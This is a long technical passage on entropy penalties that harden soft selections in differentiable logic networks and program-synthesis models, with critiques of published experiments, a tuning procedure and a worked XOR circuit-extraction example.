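The experiments covered 20 configurations with the Adam optimizer, batches of 4 to 16 examples and learning rates between 0.1 and 0.6. Every run finished within 12 hours on a single processor core. All runs used the same random seeds, so the results don't show how much accuracy depends on the starting logits.

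The learning rate also decayed exponentially, with factors between 0.9 and 1.0, which may have weakened the penalty in some configurations. If the factor applied once per epoch, a run with a factor close to 0.9 had only about 0.5% of its original learning rate left when the penalty started. With 16 examples in batches of 4, the second half of training has 200 steps. Adam changes a logit by roughly the learning rate at each step, so even from a starting rate of 0.6, the penalty could have moved each logit by only about 0.12 in total. If two logits moved in opposite directions, the difference between them would change by about 0.25, but giving one of two options a weight of 0.99 requires a difference of 4.6. Factors close to 1 avoid the problem. A delayed penalty therefore needs a learning rate that is still large enough when the penalty starts.

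The stopping rule raises a more serious question, because Belcak and Wattenhofer stopped a run as soon as its accuracy reached 1. Taken literally, this means that a run that solved its task by epoch 30 never had a penalty. The penalty would then have acted only on networks that were still making mistakes after 50 epochs, hardening wrong wires along with right ones. The solved networks, which are the ones worth reading, could have kept soft selections, since an output of 0.6 normally counts as a correct 1.

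The authors may have applied the rule differently, for instance by checking accuracy only after the penalty had started. Their public repository, *Neural Combinatorial Circuit Synthesis*, contains the training set-up, and anyone reusing the method should check the stopping condition there. A safer rule is to stop only when the extracted circuit is correct, or when accuracy is perfect and the largest weight of every selection that affects the output exceeds a threshold.

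### Tasks and results

The networks had to learn 16 small functions, each in a 2-bit and a 4-bit version. Six are arithmetic (negation, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and remainder). Another six work on the bits directly (AND, OR, XOR, NOT, and shifts by one place to the left or right). The last four route signals. A multiplexer, for example, outputs one of several input signals, selected by its other inputs.

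The datasets are tiny. A 4-bit task with two operands has 256 possible inputs, the 2-bit version has 16, and the 2-bit decoder has 2. Belcak and Wattenhofer don't specify what a circuit should output for division by zero, which accounts for 16 of the 256 inputs in 4-bit division, so anyone repeating the experiment has to decide this first.

The first number in each table cell is the share of correct output bits, and the second is the share of examples with every output bit correct.

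| Width | Examples kept | AIG | LUT | LAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 100% | 0.956 / 0.930 | 0.969 / 0.953 | 0.961 / 0.938 |
| 2 bits | 95% | 0.956 / 0.922 | 0.969 / 0.953 | 0.964 / 0.941 |
| 2 bits | 90% | 0.941 / 0.898 | 0.969 / 0.953 | 0.969 / 0.969 |
| 4 bits | 100% | 0.925 / 0.778 | 0.967 / 0.889 | 0.952 / 0.849 |
| 4 bits | 95% | 0.923 / 0.735 | 0.967 / 0.889 | 0.960 / 0.868 |
| 4 bits | 90% | 0.922 / 0.723 | 0.967 / 0.889 | 0.967 / 0.889 |

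Whole-example accuracy is more informative than per-bit accuracy. On the 4-bit demultiplexer, which forwards one signal to one of four output lines and sets the others to 0, a circuit that always outputs 0 gets 87.5% of its bits right but only half of its examples. On the complete 4-bit tasks, the three units reached whole-example accuracies of 0.778, 0.889 and 0.849.

The paper counts synthesis as successful only if the circuit is right on every input, so an average of 0.889 means that some tasks failed. Belcak and Wattenhofer give no figures for individual tasks. The average could come from a method that solves most tasks perfectly and fails badly on a few, or from one that makes some mistakes on nearly all of them. Only the first would usually give users a correct circuit.

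It is also unclear how the table combines the 20 configurations. The paper's phrase "best-performing LUT configurations" suggests that each number is the best of 20. If the authors chose the best configuration using the same examples they report results on, a single run with settings fixed in advance would probably do worse.

### Gaps and inconsistencies

The experiments include no run without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the sharpening loss hardened the selections or the task loss had already mostly hardened them. We also can't tell how much the penalty reduced accuracy. *The devil is in discretization discrepancy* (2024) makes this kind of comparison for architecture search, and reports that networks trained with stronger entropy penalties lost less accuracy when converted.

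Belcak and Wattenhofer also do not state whether they measured the accuracies on the relaxed network or on the extracted circuit. Their read-out procedure keeps a wire if its weight exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95 or above, and they do not report accuracy before and after that step. The discretization gap is therefore unknown if the accuracies were measured on the relaxed network. If they were measured on the circuit, the errors may include the gap, but it can't be separated from other sources of error.

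The claim about missing examples is harder to accept. In the main text, Belcak and Wattenhofer write that the 95% and 90% datasets test whether a network generalizes to inputs it was not trained on. In the appendix, they say they trained on the complete set and tested on a fixed subset of it. If the appendix is correct, every test example was also a training example, and the experiment did not measure generalization.

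The description of the split affects how to read two of their findings. The LAB's whole-example accuracy on 4-bit tasks rose from 0.849 to 0.889 as they left out more examples, which they take as a sign that the adder helps with induction. If only the test set shrank, the omitted examples may have been ones that the networks got wrong. The LUT's scores did not change to three decimal places, which they suggest is because these networks learn the task as a whole. But identical scores would be odd under either split. At 2 bits there is little to leave out, since 5% of the largest task is less than one example.

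Two other errors are easier to correct. The main text calls the AIG the most accurate unit and the LUT the least accurate, but in the table the AIG is last in every row and the LUT is first or tied for first in nearly all of them. The authors probably swapped the two names, because a paragraph later they describe the LAB as only slightly worse than the LUT. The paper also gives the soft version of OR as a + b, leaving out the −ab term, so the result is 2 when both inputs are 1. This doesn't affect the reported experiments, because none of the three units contains an OR gate, but it would break a network with a unit that used the formula.

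### Later work on learned wiring

Other researchers have since tested the wiring, but not the penalty, on much larger circuits. In *Towards Next-Generation Logic Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) credit the design to Belcak and Wattenhofer. They report that Google DeepMind used it in a 2023 contest held by the International Workshop on Logic & Synthesis. Contestants had to find the smallest circuit for a given table of inputs and outputs. DeepMind won after spending three more weeks optimizing the circuits that the network had produced.

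DeepMind did not release its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method as a baseline. Their version uses Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the logits before the softmax to explore different wirings during training. They describe no entropy penalty. They report accuracies for the circuit after conversion.

They used 18 circuits with 7 to 16 inputs, for which a conventional method needed about 100 to 1,200 gates. The baseline got 91.99% of output bits right on average, but only 2 of the 18 circuits were completely correct. Its accuracy on the six largest was between 81% and 90%. Changing only the random seed could shift accuracy by up to 14.5 percentage points, so the fixed seeds of the 2022 experiments are a real limitation.

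Wang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the long connections. Early in training, the quickest way to reduce the error is often to connect an output directly to a shallow layer. In one 20-layer network, the depth at which an output was connected fell almost to 0 and then settled at about 5, leaving most of the network unused. This resembles premature commitment, but it occurred without an entropy penalty, so delaying the penalty would not by itself prevent it. Removing the long connections lowered the average accuracy to 82.51%.

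The remedy keeps the long connections but multiplies the preference for each earlier layer by a fixed weight. In the deeper layers, these weights favour nearby layers. On one circuit with 12 inputs, this raised accuracy from 79.40% to 99.91%. Also giving more weight to examples the network still got wrong raised it to 100%, and the same two changes produced exact circuits on the other three problems in that comparison. The full system, which also narrows the network toward the top and lowers the softmax temperature as accuracy improves, got 14 of the 18 circuits exactly right. A sharpening loss might have helped the baseline too, but these results suggest that finding the right wires was the larger problem.

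Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Architect of the Bits World*, add that the computation needed for this kind of search grows with the square of the number of gates, and that users have to try many network depths and widths. They train a separate model to propose a rough circuit from the table of examples, then use it to set the network's size and starting connection probabilities, so training does not have to start from an arbitrary wiring.

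Learned wiring has also appeared in image classification, apparently independently of the 2022 paper. In *A Method for Optimizing Connections in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2025) train each gate input to select from 8 or 16 candidate signals, or from all the signals of the previous layer. They harden the choices late in training, as Belcak and Wattenhofer do, by lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.0001. On handwritten digits, they hardened the connections first, between epochs 160 and 200, and then the gate choices, between epochs 200 and 240.

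Mommen and colleagues reached 98.68% accuracy on the digits with 16,000 gates in two layers and every connection trainable. They compare this with the 98.47% that Petersen and colleagues obtained from 384,000 gates with fixed random wires. In networks deeper than two layers, making every connection trainable slightly reduced accuracy, and restricting each input to 8 or 16 candidates worked better. A three-layer network restricted this way, with 4,000 gates per layer, reached 98.14%.

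## Setting the strength of the penalty and when it starts

After initial experiments whose results they do not report, Belcak and Wattenhofer set σ to 1.0 and started the penalty after epoch 50. Neither value is safe to reuse for another network. The strength of the penalty at a given σ depends on how the code adds up the entropies and on the scale of the task loss, and its effect also depends on how much training remains when it starts.

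### Sum or average

Averaging the entropies instead of summing them would make the push on each of the 320 wiring selections in the largest two-input circuit networks 320 times weaker. Some papers divide by more than the number of selections. *DiNTS* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) searched for networks that outline organs and tumours in three-dimensional medical scans. Its search network has 12 layers with 10 candidate connections each, and every connection chooses among 5 operations. The paper divides the summed entropy of these 120 choices by 12 × 10 × 5, so each choice gets 1/600 of the push that a plain sum would give. A second entropy term covers each layer's choice among 1,023 patterns of connections and is divided by 12 × 1,023, so it stays below 0.007 even when all patterns are equally likely.

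*Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* instead adds up the entropies of 28 choices among 7 operations. The total can reach 54.5 nats, while a classifier that guesses among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. When the coefficient is held constant, it is 1, the same value He and colleagues use by the end of training, but their penalty pushes on a single operation choice 600 times less strongly. He and colleagues tested the effect of removing another loss term but not the entropy terms, so it is unclear how much hardening such a weak penalty caused.

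The task loss has the same problem. Common implementations of binary cross-entropy average over output bits as well as examples. For a circuit with 8 outputs, this makes every slope of the task loss an eighth of what it would be with a sum over outputs, so the same σ is eight times stronger relative to the task loss.

Summing the penalty over selections is the safer default, because a given σ then puts the same weight on each selection's penalty however many selections there are. σ still needs retuning after the network is enlarged, because each selection may then matter less to the output. Its task slope would be smaller, and the penalty would outweigh it more easily at the same σ.

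### Whether to divide by log n

A selection among n options has a maximum entropy of log n, so selections with more options can add more to the total entropy. In the circuit network that adds two 4-bit numbers, a first-layer selection has 8 options and a maximum entropy of 2.08 nats, while a fourth-layer selection has 128 options and a maximum of 4.85 nats. Dividing each selection's entropy by its log n puts them all on the same scale from 0 to 1.

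This normalized entropy is useful for plots, but dividing by log n inside the loss is harder to justify. Near a tie, every weight is close to 1/n, and the penalty's push on option j is approximately σ(z_j − z̄)/n, where z̄ is the average logit. Under plain gradient descent, the 128-option selection therefore starts to sharpen 16 times more slowly than the 8-option one. The task's push on the same logit shrinks by the same factor, so the balance between task and penalty does not depend on n. Dividing by log n would upset that balance. Once both selections have narrowed to two options, the penalty would be 2.3 times weaker for the 128-option selection in the fourth layer because of 126 options that no longer matter.

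### Constant, delayed and rising penalties

A delay protects against premature commitment by letting the task loss correct bad starting logits before the penalty can lock them in. In the earlier example of two options with random starting logits, σ = 1 and a task slope of G = 0.2, a penalty that acts from the first step hardens 44% of selections on the wrong option. During a delay only the task loss acts, and under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the wrong option's lead shrinks from d to d′ in

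[(d + sinh d) − (d′ + sinh d′)] / (ηG)

steps, where sinh d = (exp(d) − exp(−d))/2. With η = 0.1, direct calculation gives the following shares.

| Steps before the penalty starts | Selections that harden on the wrong option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 300 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |

The calculation assumes that the task slope favours the right option throughout. In a real network the early slopes may point the wrong way, so the delay before the penalty starts has to last at least until they settle.

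Starting the penalty too late is also a mistake, because it needs time to work. With two options, plain gradient descent and no task gradient, moving the leading weight from 0.6 to 0.99 takes about 18/(ησ) steps, where η is the learning rate and σ is the penalty strength. With η = 0.01, that is 1,800 steps for σ = 1 and 18,000 for σ = 0.1. Adam changes these numbers, but how hard the selection becomes still depends on σ, the learning rate and the number of steps left. Belcak and Wattenhofer found that the right threshold for accepting a wire when reading out their circuits depended on all three.

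Raising σ gradually is a compromise between an early and a late start. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* compared several schedules over 50 epochs of architecture search on CIFAR-10. Each error below is for the chosen architecture after retraining from scratch, so it reflects the quality of that architecture, not the accuracy lost in conversion.

| How the strength changes | Test error |
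|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.76% ± 0.09 |
| Exponential rise, slow at first | 2.78% ± 0.11 |
| Constant | 2.64% ± 0.14 |
| Step | 2.60% ± 0.07 |
| Logarithmic rise, fast at first | 2.56% ± 0.06 |
| Linear rise | 2.54% ± 0.02 |

The paper says a moderately fast rise works better because the penalty interferes with the search in early epochs. The ranking fits that explanation, but the linear rise beats the constant penalty by only 0.10 points, less than the spread of the constant runs. The comparison with no penalty is weaker than it looks, because the 2.76% error for no penalty matches the published result for DARTS, the original method of this kind. The new search builds on a later variant, PC-DARTS, which the same paper lists at 2.57%. Compared with PC-DARTS, the constant penalty did slightly worse and the linear rise was about equal.

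He and colleagues also raise the coefficient linearly, but they delay training the selections as well as applying the penalty. For the first 11,000 iterations they train only the network's ordinary weights. For the next 10,000 they train both the weights and the selections, while the coefficient rises from 0 to 1. The options already work reasonably well when the selections start learning, although the penalty starts growing at the same time. They do not report a run with a different schedule.

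When a network chooses both its connections and its operations, one kind of choice can be hardened first. *Discretization-Aware Architecture Search* got its lowest single error, 2.42%, by penalizing connections from the start and operations only from epoch 8, with both penalties scaled by a common factor that grew linearly. The reverse order gave 2.49% at best, a difference too small to show which order is better. Mommen and colleagues also hardened connections before gates in their logic networks. A plausible reason for this order is that the best operation for a unit depends on the signals it receives.

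### A target entropy instead of a fixed strength

One can also specify how hard the selections should become and let training adjust σ. Reinforcement learning already had a similar method, but for keeping entropy high. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) constrains average entropy to stay at or above a target and treats the coefficient of the entropy bonus as the constraint's multiplier. The coefficient therefore rises when the agent's behaviour becomes too predictable, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

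*DiPRL* reverses the inequality and maximizes reward subject to H ≤ H̄, where H is the entropy of a program's structure and H̄ is the target. If Soft Actor-Critic code is reused here, the sign of the update has to be reversed too, or σ will fall when the entropy is too high.

Each program is either a single action or an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, take this action, otherwise run the rest", where the rest is another such program. A condition checks whether a weighted sum of measurements, such as positions and speeds, is greater than zero. One such program balances a pole on a cart with a single condition on the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and it gets the maximum score of 500.

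Nobody knows before training how many conditions a task needs, so *DiPRL* expands every possible program into a tree, up to a depth of 6 in the experiments. Each node has one probability for ending with an action and another for adding a condition. Multiplying these probabilities along a path from the root gives the probability of one complete program. The relaxed network computes the action probabilities of every path and averages them, weighted by the path probabilities, which are the same in every situation.

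If every node gives equal probability to ending and continuing, the six depths have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32. The entropy over paths is then 1.34 nats, or 75% of the maximum, log 6 = 1.79. In this language a program's depth fully identifies its path, so the penalty needs only the six depth probabilities p_d:

H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d

Path entropy multiplies each node's entropy by the probability of reaching that node, whereas the plain sum of the node entropies would be 5 log 2 = 3.47 nats in the same example. A soft choice in a branch the program almost never reaches therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, which makes sense because conversion will delete the branch anyway. The weighting also means that the structural choice in *DiPRL* amounts to one selection among six options, so its results are only indirect evidence about networks with hundreds or thousands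 of interacting selections.

### How the strength adjusts itself

With J for the expected reward, training maximizes

J − σ(H − H̄), with σ ≥ 0

over the program and its parameters. The update for the strength is

σ ← σ + η_σ(H − H̄)

where η_σ is a separate learning rate. While the entropy is above the target, σ grows, and once the entropy is below it, σ shrinks. *DiPRL* adjusts log σ instead of σ so that the strength stays positive. It starts at log σ = −10, or σ ≈ 0.00005, keeps log σ between −10 and 10, and uses a learning rate of 0.0001.

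With these settings, the penalty takes a long time to take effect. If Adam performs the update, log σ rises by about 0.0001 per step, so σ needs roughly 54,000 updates to reach 0.01 and 100,000 to reach 1. A shorter training run may end before the penalty has any effect, since σ would still be below 0.0004 after 20,000 updates. Plain gradient descent on log σ is even slower, because the chain rule multiplies each step by σ, making the first steps smaller than 0.00000001. It therefore helps to plot σ during training and to choose its starting value and rate to suit the number of updates available.

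The entropy also does not settle at the target, which in practice determines when the penalty begins to weaken. In the earlier example of a unit that does best with an equal blend of two bits, the blend is stable for σ below 0.25, and above that value the selection moves to a corner. No constant σ holds it at a low but positive entropy. An automatic update raises σ past 0.25, the entropy falls below the target, and σ then declines too late to bring it back up, because every corner is a local minimum for any positive σ. The final entropies in *DiPRL* are consistent with this. Its target was 10% of the maximum, but the average entropy at the end was at most 0.4% of the maximum on the five tasks with discrete actions and at most 2.4% on the four with continuous ones.

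*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, gives a more general reason to adjust the strength automatically. A badly chosen coefficient makes training solve the wrong problem. Automatic adjustment requires choosing an update rate instead, but a bad rate only makes training solve the intended problem poorly. In one of the paper's experiments, no coefficient in a sweep over six orders of magnitude met a target of 70%. On a non-convex example, the automatic method found the right answer at every constraint level tested, but only when the update included enough damping to prevent oscillation.

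*Robust Calibration of Large Vision-Language Adapters* (2024), by contrast, warns that such multipliers can make the training of deep networks unstable or prevent it from converging. It instead recommends a fixed penalty function that is zero while the constraint holds and grows with the size of the violation. For entropy, that would be σ·max(0, H − H̄), which no longer sharpens a selection once it is hard enough. The paper used this kind of penalty to keep a classifier's logits within a range, so it offers no direct evidence about sharpening.

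Another option is to lower the target during training. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) does this because a single constant target can need a lot of tuning. It starts with a target equal to the maximum entropy and lowers it by a constant factor each time the agent's entropy settles near it. A sharpening loss could use the same schedule, so that the constraint would have no effect at first and would then tighten step by step. However, a selection that suddenly put nearly all its weight on one option would skip the intermediate targets.

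A target for the average entropy can hide failures in a network with many selections. For example, an average of 5% of the maximum over 320 selections can mean 304 hard choices and 16 completely undecided ones. Giving each selection its own target and σ avoids this. *Position* argues that the extra computation is negligible for a moderate number of constraints.

### What a target guarantees

*DiPRL* justifies its constraint with the bound introduced earlier, by which the most likely path has a probability of at least exp(−H). Conversion keeps that path and discards the remaining weight, m. Since exp(−H) is never less than 1 − H,

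m ≤ 1 − exp(−H) ≤ H

A tighter limit holds when H is below log 2. For a given largest weight above one half, entropy is lowest when one other option holds all the remaining weight. The worst case is therefore a selection with only two nonzero weights, and solving −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) = H for m below one half gives the largest weight that conversion could discard. The next table applies both limits to a target of 0.1 log n, the rule that *DiPRL* uses.

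| Options n | Target 0.1 log n (nats) | Simple bound on m | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.179 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| 16 | 0.277 | 24.2% | 7.9% |
| 128 | 0.485 | 38.4% | 18.9% |

The rule is reasonable for six options but loose for 128, where a selection can meet the target with nearly a fifth of its weight on the runner-up. When the number of options varies across a network, a fixed target in nats is more consistent. A target of about 0.18 nats limits the discarded weight to 4.4% for any number of options.

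*DiPRL* extends the bound from weight to reward:

|J_extracted − J_relaxed| ≤ Δ·m/(1 − γ)

Δ is the largest difference in value between the kept and discarded paths in any situation. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, determines how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 100Δm, so an entropy of 0.179 nats guarantees only that the change is below about 16Δ, or 4.4Δ with the sharper limit. At 0.4% of the maximum entropy, the change is at most 0.7Δ. The bound also doesn't cover the step that replaces each smooth condition used in training, which gives weight to both of its branches, with a hard threshold in the final program. The paper reports that this kind of replacement can destroy performance even when the structural entropy is almost zero.

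### What the penalty gained and cost

The paper compares *DiPRL* with the method it extends. That earlier method uses the same tree without an entropy penalty, converts the network partway through training and then fine-tunes the result. Each number below averages three training runs, and higher is better in every row. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. In Pusher2D, a robot arm pushes a puck to a target, and in Ant CrossMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze.

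| Task | No penalty, relaxed | No penalty, converted | No penalty, fine-tuned | *DiPRL*, final program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MountainCar | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| Pusher2D | −82.4 | −102.7 | −80.4 | −78.6 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

On DoorKey, where the agent fetches a key and unlocks a door, conversion halved the reward of the unpenalized network. Before conversion, its entropy was 77% of the maximum, equivalent to about four equally likely programs, so extracting one program discarded much of what had produced the reward. Fine-tuning restored the average reward, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.39. *DiPRL* reached 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01, close to the 0.97 of an ordinary neural network.

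On Ant CrossMaze, the penalty avoided a large loss at conversion but also lowered the reward. The unpenalized network lost 870 points when it was converted and regained only about a third of them. *DiPRL* finished with a working program, but it scored 220 points, well below the relaxed network's 363. The standard deviations are 76 and 180 over three runs, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The gap could also be larger with equal training, because the unpenalized method had used only half of its training budget before conversion, while *DiPRL* used all of its budget. However, the final programs of *DiPRL* stopped closer to the goal on average than the relaxed network did (1.76 against 2.79). The reward also includes survival, effort and contact forces, so the programs may be worse at walking rather than at finding their way.

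On MountainCar, the unpenalized network was already 62 points behind *DiPRL* before conversion and lost only 6 points on conversion, so a smaller discretization gap cannot explain the result. The penalty, or the longer single phase of training it made possible, must have helped the network learn a better policy.

The entropy penalty does not favour short programs either, since choosing depth 6 with certainty gives the same zero entropy as choosing depth 1 with certainty. On MountainCar, the final programs had an average depth of 3.67 with *DiPRL* and 1.33 without the penalty. *DiPRL*'s programs were at least as deep as those trained without the penalty on all nine tasks, so part of its advantage comes with more conditions to read. Someone who wants short programs needs a separate penalty on length.

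### Other targets and fixed strengths

*DiPRL* tests how much the settings matter in two sets of experiments. The first varies the target. On DoorKey, the usual target of 0.1 log D, where D is the maximum depth of 6, scored 0.95 and a target of 0 scored 0.61, as mentioned earlier, while a target of log D scored only 0.19. The entropy can never exceed log D, so that target never raises σ from its tiny starting value, and the run is in effect one without a penalty. The log D target also did worse than the usual one on LunarLander, a task of landing a spacecraft softly, scoring 214 against 260.

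For a target of 0, two runs at about 0.92 and one at 0 would produce both the average and the standard deviation (0.43). An aggressive target may therefore cause occasional complete failures rather than a general loss of quality. Reporting only an average would hide this, and a single run would probably not show it.

The second set replaces the automatic update with a constant strength. The first number in each cell is the reward of the relaxed network and the second is that of the extracted program, without fine-tuning.

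| Strength σ | DoorKey | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.94 → 0.70 | −111.4 → −112.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 → 0.13 | −111.9 → −112.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 → 0.91 | −111.2 → −113.5 |
| Automatic | 0.95 → 0.95 | −113.4 → −110.8 |

On MountainCar, even the weakest of these penalties was enough. With σ = 0, the relaxed network scored −148.2 and the extracted program −173.7. On DoorKey, σ = 0.001 and 0.01 left large gaps between the network and the program, while 0.5 nearly closed the gap. The relaxed reward on DoorKey was lower at 0.01 than at either 0.001 or 0.5, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of σ.

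A constant strength of 0.5 did nearly as well as automatic adjustment on DoorKey, but on LunarLander both 0.1 and 0.5 earned much less reward than the automatic setting. *DiPRL* attributes this to strong penalties that force a choice before the agent has explored the useful branches. All the settings solved the pole-balancing task, so an easy problem is a poor test of whether σ is right.

The automatic strength started near zero and grew, whereas the constant strengths applied from the first step. Its advantage could therefore come from the late start alone. If so, a constant penalty with a delayed start would work equally well and be simpler to implement, but *DiPRL* did not test this.

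### A tuning procedure

1. Train without the penalty first, convert the network and measure the gap over at least three runs. If the gap is negligible, the network doesn't need a sharpening loss. The evidence for this step is good, since gaps range from under 0.1% on handwritten digits to the collapse on Ant CrossMaze.

2. Sum the entropies over selections, leave out the division by log n, and log the task loss and the normalized entropy of each selection separately. This advice rests on calculation, not on a comparison of trained networks.

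3. Keep the penalty off until the task loss has flattened, then raise σ linearly. The calculation above and the architecture-search results both favour a gradual or delayed start, but the measured differences are small. Check that the learning rate has not decayed too far by then.

4. For the final value of σ, start where the penalty's push on a typical undecided selection is about as large as the task's push, and try values ten times smaller and larger. The starting point is a rule of thumb. The wide range has experimental support, because the best constant in *DiPRL* differed between tasks.

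5. Choose among these values by the performance of the extracted model on validation data. Here the evidence is direct: on DoorKey, the relaxed reward would favour σ = 0.001 over 0.5 (0.94 against 0.92), but the extracted programs scored 0.70 and 0.91.

6. If no single value works across tasks, switch to a target entropy with automatic adjustment. A target of 0.1 log n has support from five tasks with three runs each, all for one selection among six options. For selections with many more options, about 0.18 nats is a safer starting point by the worst-case calculation.

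7. When the result is poor, compare the relaxed and extracted models before changing anything. If both are poor and the entropy fell early, start later or lower σ. If only the extracted model is poor and the entropy is still high, raise σ or train for longer. These responses follow from the *DiPRL* ablations, although three runs per setting make it easy to mistake an unlucky run for a bad value of σ. If only the extracted model is poor but the entropy is already close to zero, a stronger penalty will not help.

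## Converting the trained network and reading it

After training, we convert the network by keeping the winner of each selection and removing any units that don't lead to an output. We can then simplify and test the resulting model. The procedure below follows the read-out rule in an appendix to Belcak and Wattenhofer's circuit paper and adds a few checks.

### Finding the winners

The first step is to list every selection in the network with its entropy, largest weight, winner and runner-up. The entropy and the largest weight are both useful because neither determines the other. A selection among 128 options with a largest weight of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20 nats if one other option has the remaining 0.05, but 0.44 nats if the other 127 share it equally.

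Belcak and Wattenhofer keep a wire in the circuit if its softmax weight exceeds a threshold, which could usually be 0.95 or above. Any threshold of at least 0.5 guarantees that no input keeps two wires. Sorting the largest weight from each selection helps in choosing the threshold. If the penalty has worked, most of these weights will be close to 1, and the threshold should go in the gap below them.

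The list should include choices inside the units as well as wires. For example, if a LUT-adder block has settled on the adder's carry output, its look-up table no longer matters, and neither does its fourth input, which only the table uses.

*Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025) converts the trained network by choosing the option with the largest weight for each gate's type and for each of its two inputs, with no threshold. This always produces a complete circuit, but a choice with a weight of 0.34 against 0.33 for the runner-up looks the same as one with a weight of 0.99. A threshold reveals the close calls but leaves some gates without an input. The two rules work well together if the conversion keeps the largest-weight option everywhere, so that the circuit runs, and flags every selection whose weight falls below the threshold.

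Many flagged selections don't affect the output, and the next step removes them. The rest can be resolved by comparing the signals of the leading candidates over all inputs or a large sample. If the signals are identical, either wire will do. If they differ, one can build a circuit for each candidate and test each circuit. Three undecided selections with two serious candidates each give only 8 circuits, but 20 such selections give more than a million. With that many, it makes more sense to resume training with the penalty on.

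### Tracing back from the outputs

We first mark the output units, then follow each kept wire back to its source and mark that too, until only the network's inputs remain. Unmarked units cannot affect the output, so we can remove them all.

The recursive formula that Belcak and Wattenhofer print keeps some units that don't lead to an output. At each step, it collects every unit with a wire to any later unit, so a unit that feeds only a dead unit stays in the circuit. The formula should instead collect only units with a wire to one already marked for keeping.

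The trace should also skip inputs that a gate ignores, such as the second input of a gate that passes its first input through. *eXpLogic* (Wormald, Koblah and colleagues, 2025) points out that a gate that always outputs the same value blocks every path through it.

### XOR as a worked example

Suppose a network has learned the earlier XOR circuit of four 1 − ab gates, with a weight of 0.96 on each correct wire and 0.04 on one alternative to it.

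| Selection | Winner (0.96) | Rival (0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| n, first input | a | b |
| n, second input | b | a |
| p, first input | a | b |
| p, second input | n | b |
| q, first input | b | a |
| q, second input | n | a |
| output, first input | p | q |
| output, second input | q | p |

The network also contains two spare units, m in the first layer and r in the second. One of r's inputs comes from m with a weight of 0.97, the other is split between n (0.55) and a (0.45), and nothing uses r's output.

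All eight wires in the table pass a threshold of 0.95, and each selection has an entropy of 0.168 nats. Tracing back from the output marks p and q, then n, a and b. The trace doesn't reach r or m, so both are removed, and r's undecided input is no longer a problem. The formula as printed would have kept m because m has a wire to r.

For a = 1 and b = 0, the first gate in the relaxed network receives 0.96 and 0.04 instead of 1 and 0. The gates then compute the following values.

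n = 1 − 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.962
p = 1 − 0.96 × 0.923 = 0.114
q = 1 − 0.04 × 0.963 = 0.961
output = 1 − 0.148 × 0.928 = 0.863

The 0.923 in the second line is p's second input, which is 0.96 × 0.962 from n plus 0.04 × 0 from b. In the extracted circuit, n = 1, p = 0, q = 1 and the output is 1. The relaxed network is off by 0.038 at n, 0.114 at p and 0.137 at the output, so the error grows from layer to layer even though every wire has the same leftover weight.

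| a, b | Relaxed output | Extracted output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.863 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.863 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.078 | 0 |

The error grows with depth. Suppose the output goes into a second XOR circuit with the same weights, whose other input is 0. The correct answer is still 1, and the extracted circuit gives 1 at any depth, but the relaxed output falls to 0.759. It is 0.677 after three such circuits and 0.465 after seven, which rounds to the wrong bit.

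Conversion improves the result here because the winning wires form a correct circuit and no later layer has adapted to the leftover weight.

A worst-case calculation shows how the threshold should depend on depth. If every wire has a weight of at least 1 − ε, let e_k be the largest possible difference between the relaxed and extracted outputs of a gate in layer k. The error of a 1 − ab gate is at most the sum of the errors of its two inputs, so

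e_k ≤ 2(ε + (1 − ε)e_{k−1}), with e_0 = 0

At ε = 0.05, the bound exceeds 0.5 in the third layer, so a threshold of 0.95 does not guarantee that the relaxed and extracted outputs round to the same bit. In a four-layer network, that guarantee requires a weight of about 0.983 on every wire.

### Simplifying the circuit

After conversion, all signals are 0 or 1, so a² = a and the ordinary rules of Boolean algebra apply. In the XOR circuit, a·n = a(1 − ab) = a − a²b, which equals a(1 − b), or "a and not b". Gate p therefore outputs the opposite of "a and not b", and q the opposite of "b and not a". The output is "a and not b, or b and not a", the usual definition of XOR. Simplifying a relaxed network this way would change what it computes. At a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, for example, a(1 − ab) is 0.495 but a(1 − b) is 0.45.

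Software can simplify larger circuits. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025), for instance, simplifies its extracted rules with SymPy, a symbolic algebra library.

Kresse, Yu and Lampert (2025), in *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks*, measured how much exact simplification removes from a large network. They first deleted gates whose output no other gate uses. They then wrote each remaining gate as a Boolean expression of the network's inputs and merged gates in the same layer that give the same output for every possible input. These merges cannot change the network's output. Checking all pairs would take too long, so their program simplifies each expression, groups the gates by a rough fingerprint, and runs an exact check only within each group.

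The tests used networks of 36,000 gates in three layers, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The counts in each row below come from a single run.

| Layers with learned wiring | Test accuracy | Gates after deleting unread ones | Gates after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 32,058 | 31,897 |
| 2 | 56.6% | 33,575 | 31,774 |
| 3 | 55.6% | 35,514 | 31,436 |

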